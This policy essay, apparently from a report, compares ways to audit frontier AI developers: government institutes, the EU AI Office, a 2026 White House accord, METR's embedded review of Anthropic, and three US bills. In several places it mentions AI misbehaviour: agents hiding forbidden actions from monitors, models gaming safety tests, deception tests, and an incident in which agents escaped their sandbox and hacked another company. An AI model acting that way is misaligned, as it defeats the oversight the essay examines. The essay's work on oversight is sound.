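The American cooling-off rules don't close the gap either, because they restrict former staff's contact with the government, not which jobs they take. A tester can join a developer the next day and help it prepare for the next government test. The KPMG affair showed how this can go wrong. A one-year ban on joining any company whose models a person had tested would help, but it would deter the researchers the institutes want unless the government paid them for that year, as some private employers do when they enforce a similar clause. Because the institutes have so few staff, the cost of paying them would be modest.

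In a field with so few employers, recusal can also deprive a team of expertise it needs. If four of a team's ten senior testers came from the developer whose model they are due to test next, a strict rule removes the four who know that developer's methods best. It may be better to let them advise on the method while others run the test and write the conclusion, and to name both groups in the report. This works only if someone publishes the report or at least shows it to people outside the office.

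### Brussels has the power and buys the tests

The European Union, by contrast, began with legal powers. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine the developer. The Commission gave this work to its AI Office, which then had to find people who could do it.

By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, a larger number than the American centre has had. But they include lawyers, economists and policy officials, and they cover the whole act as well as research and industrial policy. Only some work on the safety of the most capable models. The office also has to recruit within the EU's ordinary pay scales and procedures, while AI companies can make an offer within days.

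It therefore buys some of the expertise. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million, in six lots, for technical help in assessing general-purpose models. Five lots covered particular risks, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. The act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and a scientific panel of up to 60 outside specialists can alert the office to a dangerous model.

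The sum is small, an average of €1.5 million for each of the six lots. The British institute spends the same total in roughly six or seven weeks. But contracts let the office use people who would never apply for a post in Brussels, and it can change suppliers as the risks change. However, the same evaluators may also want work from the developers, who can pay more. The Commission should at least require contractors to disclose such work and bar them from evaluating their clients' models.

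Contracting also leaves the office with a problem that the British and American institutes don't have. If the Commission fines a developer because of a failed test, the developer will probably challenge the test in court. The office will then need enough skilled staff of its own to explain why the method was sound and the result reliable.

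## Outside auditors in US plans for AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Under this plan, the companies hire their own outside testers, whereas the European Commission hires testers itself. The accord is based on a system that large companies already use to check their accounts.

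### Four layers from corporate finance

National Law Review describes four layers of control in the accord. Each has a close equivalent in financial reporting:

| Layer | White House accord | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company monitors its models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unintended access to computer systems | Managers control payments, records and the figures they report |
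| Internal checking | A team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | An internal audit department does the same |
| External auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator tests the controls | A registered audit firm follows official standards and publishes an opinion |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive both sets of reports and see that managers fix the problems | Independent directors choose the auditor and oversee its work |

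The first two layers change little, because many developers already have internal safety teams. The third is new for most of them, but it is much weaker than the system it is modelled on. The accord does not name auditors, set their qualifications, define a test of their independence or specify a method for their audits. Nobody has to publish the results. No agency supervises the companies, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty, although Trump called it "morally binding". The board committee has no stated duty to act in a particular way when an auditor finds a serious problem.

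The lack of a standard is probably the hardest of these gaps to fill. Suppose a company uses an automated monitor to stop its AI agents from entering systems without permission. An auditor could plant 200 forbidden actions and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 190, its true detection rate for actions of that kind is probably between 91% and 97%. But nobody has set a pass mark, and a real agent may hide its actions better than the auditor did.

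The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" AI before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also score well on a safety test because its training taught it to game the test. AI auditors have no rulebook comparable to the accounting profession's standards, which the audit regulator was able to copy in 2003.

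The companies have little time to write one. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to meet by then to review compliance.

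The auditor may therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. One advantage is that an experienced evaluator could help write the standard. But it would then be checking its own advice, a familiar conflict of interest in accounting.

The accord also leaves room for a later law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as a decision not to legislate yet. Meanwhile, the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which the firm warns may raise antitrust concerns. If Congress does legislate, the standards they agree on will be the obvious text to borrow. These closed meetings of six developers include even fewer outsiders than the committee that wrote the first boiler code.

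### Who could do the audits

METR, the non-profit that came up with the idea of frontier safety policies, has had more access inside an AI developer than any other outside evaluator. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models.

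In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

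Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell told Global Security Mag, though he would rather have them there than not. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had asked for.

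Other candidates have narrower experience:

- Apollo Research looks for deception in AI models. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published the advice alongside the finished model.
- AVERI, a non-profit that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage founded, works mainly on methods and standards for AI audits.
- Accounting and certification firms know how to check that a company follows its own procedures, and their clients pay them. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that one of them, Schellman, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. This is the standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management.
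- Security firms attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses. This suits the accord's concern about unintended access, but it is little help in judging what a model knows about biology.

Access also depends on whether a developer's staff can speak freely without fearing for their jobs. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, three employees lost their jobs in October for what the company called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a CNBC article, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

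There are few evaluators, but the shortage may be manageable. METR's latest assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to study one question. If an audit took as much work for each of the four dangers the accord lists, auditing six companies once would take 660 person-weeks, which 14 people could do in a year. Auditing each company four times a year, to keep up with new models, would take 57 people. That is few compared with the accounting regulator's 480 inspectors, but Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers even when it has the money.

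### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had already shown how an outside review can improve a company's reasoning without overturning its conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and found its evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence had since supported that conclusion. An audit that gave only a pass or a fail would not have shown that METR accepted the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

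From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff carried out a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers, and held about fifteen interviews. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The main measure was an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A year of work therefore produced as much progress as about 23 months at the earlier rate (18 to 34 months).

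The answer also depended on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

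METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the rate has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Exaggeration may explain some of the gap between 12 and 2, but faster individual work also doesn't translate directly into faster progress for a company, because some steps have to wait for others.

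These estimates matter because Anthropic's revised safety policy set a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

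METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would have understood something different from "roughly 2, and possibly more". Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out the difference, and an evaluator who needed Anthropic's permission to publish might not have been able to do so.

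### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

For this assessment, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

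Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but withholding them leaves the public with little evidence. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

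Investors don't see a financial auditor's working papers either, but the audit regulator's inspectors have the power to read them. Nobody has that power over METR's file on Anthropic. A government office that could read such files in confidence would answer most of Anthropic's objection, because the office would not be a competitor.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties this close to a client would probably have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

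The last point is the most serious, because METR can refuse a company's money but can't do this kind of work without its cooperation. METR openly describes the effect in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Its choices were mostly defensible for a pilot, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to make them.

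The November findings are some evidence against the charge of capture. An organisation that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have announced that the company's public report understated the acceleration, especially as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the findings don't show how METR would behave if Anthropic threatened to end its access.

### Illinois requires audits and California vets auditors

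Illinois and California have passed laws on outside auditors. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires safety audits of developers, a requirement that California and New York had dropped from their own bills in 2025. In October 2026, California enacted new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

The two approaches complement each other. A duty to hire an auditor does little good if anyone can claim to be one, and an official process for approving auditors gives other states and private buyers a list to choose from. A company that signed the White House accord could use the list too, since the accord doesn't define an auditor.

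In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, said it would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but mostly leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

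Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the earlier version, has so far not formally joined it.

### Three federal bills

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none is law.

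FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess developers or their models with the government's approval. SAFE would use the government's own evaluators.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer | An auditor that the company hires | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
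| What the developer must satisfy | Its own controls | No binding federal safety standards | A regulator, which must approve a model before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Can the government block a model? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the July version of FRONTIER, a new under secretary of commerce would have licensed verifiers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Licensing determines who may enter the market, but not which verifier a developer gets. If developers can choose among the licensed verifiers and pay them directly, the verifiers could end up competing to be lenient, as Charlie Bullock predicted would happen under Anthropic's draft bill. Losing a client would also hurt a verifier more than it hurts an accounting firm, because there are only five or six large developers to serve, and a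 verifier that upset one of them might lose a fifth of its market.

Congress could avoid this by charging developers a levy and letting the regulator assign a verifier to each one. Compulsory charges already fund both the PCAOB and NERC. The levy would cost developers about as much as hiring a verifier themselves.

Under SAFE, evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally, as well as before release. METR's work makes the advantage of this earlier access clearer. Much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models that its own researchers were already using. A check only before release, as in MONITOR's licensing system, would come too late to affect that use.

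The SAFE draft would also let the government's testing centre require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on the pace of growth would be difficult to enforce with current measurements. If the limit were twice the historical pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, which ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 times that pace, could not show whether the company had broken it. Limits on inputs such as computing power, which the draft also allows, would be easier to check.

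Liability could give developers a reason to want strict auditors, much as boiler insurers wanted strict inspectors. Under SAFE, a developer would be liable when its model takes unintended actions against third parties. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to third parties, and a strict audit would halve that chance. A developer that must pay for the damage would save $50 million on average by having the audit. This incentive fails if the damage exceeds everything the company owns, so liability can't replace the power to block a model.

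Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could use that power to issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the company would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in nearly three years at its earlier rate. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, but Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

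### Private verifiers or government testers

Supporters of private verification argue that the government can't keep up with AI. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he said that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. OSHA's chemical limits are an example of the frozen rules he is worried about.

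The skills needed for these audits are also mostly outside government. METR helps public bodies in the United States, Britain and the EU, and has published tests of the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. This is close to the work the accord proposes for an external auditor. METR also investigated an attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face. A new government team would need time to learn this work.

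However, private verifiers may not be faster to build. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a national framework with mandatory government testing and independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Commenting on the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a private system would also have to start from scratch. It suggested that a government service could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. A market of private verifiers makes more sense where thousands of companies need inspecting.

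The institute also warned that a testing requirement is only as strong as the government centre behind it. This is a weakness in the SAFE draft because the American centre has a small budget and has changed directors rapidly. Congress would have to pay for a much larger staff before embedded evaluators could be more than a small, poorly equipped group.

The official test of hacking ability is classified, which gives the government an advantage that private firms can't easily buy. A verifier whose staff lack security clearances can't run the test or find out why a model failed it. Some private evaluators could get clearances, but this takes time, and the government could withdraw them from people it disliked.

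FRONTIER seems the weakest of the three designs on standards. Without binding federal safety standards, each verifier would have to decide how much danger is acceptable, and developers would soon learn which verifier was most lenient. Private evaluators can measure how often a monitor fails or how quickly a model is improving, but a public body should decide what failure rate is tolerable. It could start with the controls that the accord's signatories have promised to put in place by 31 January.
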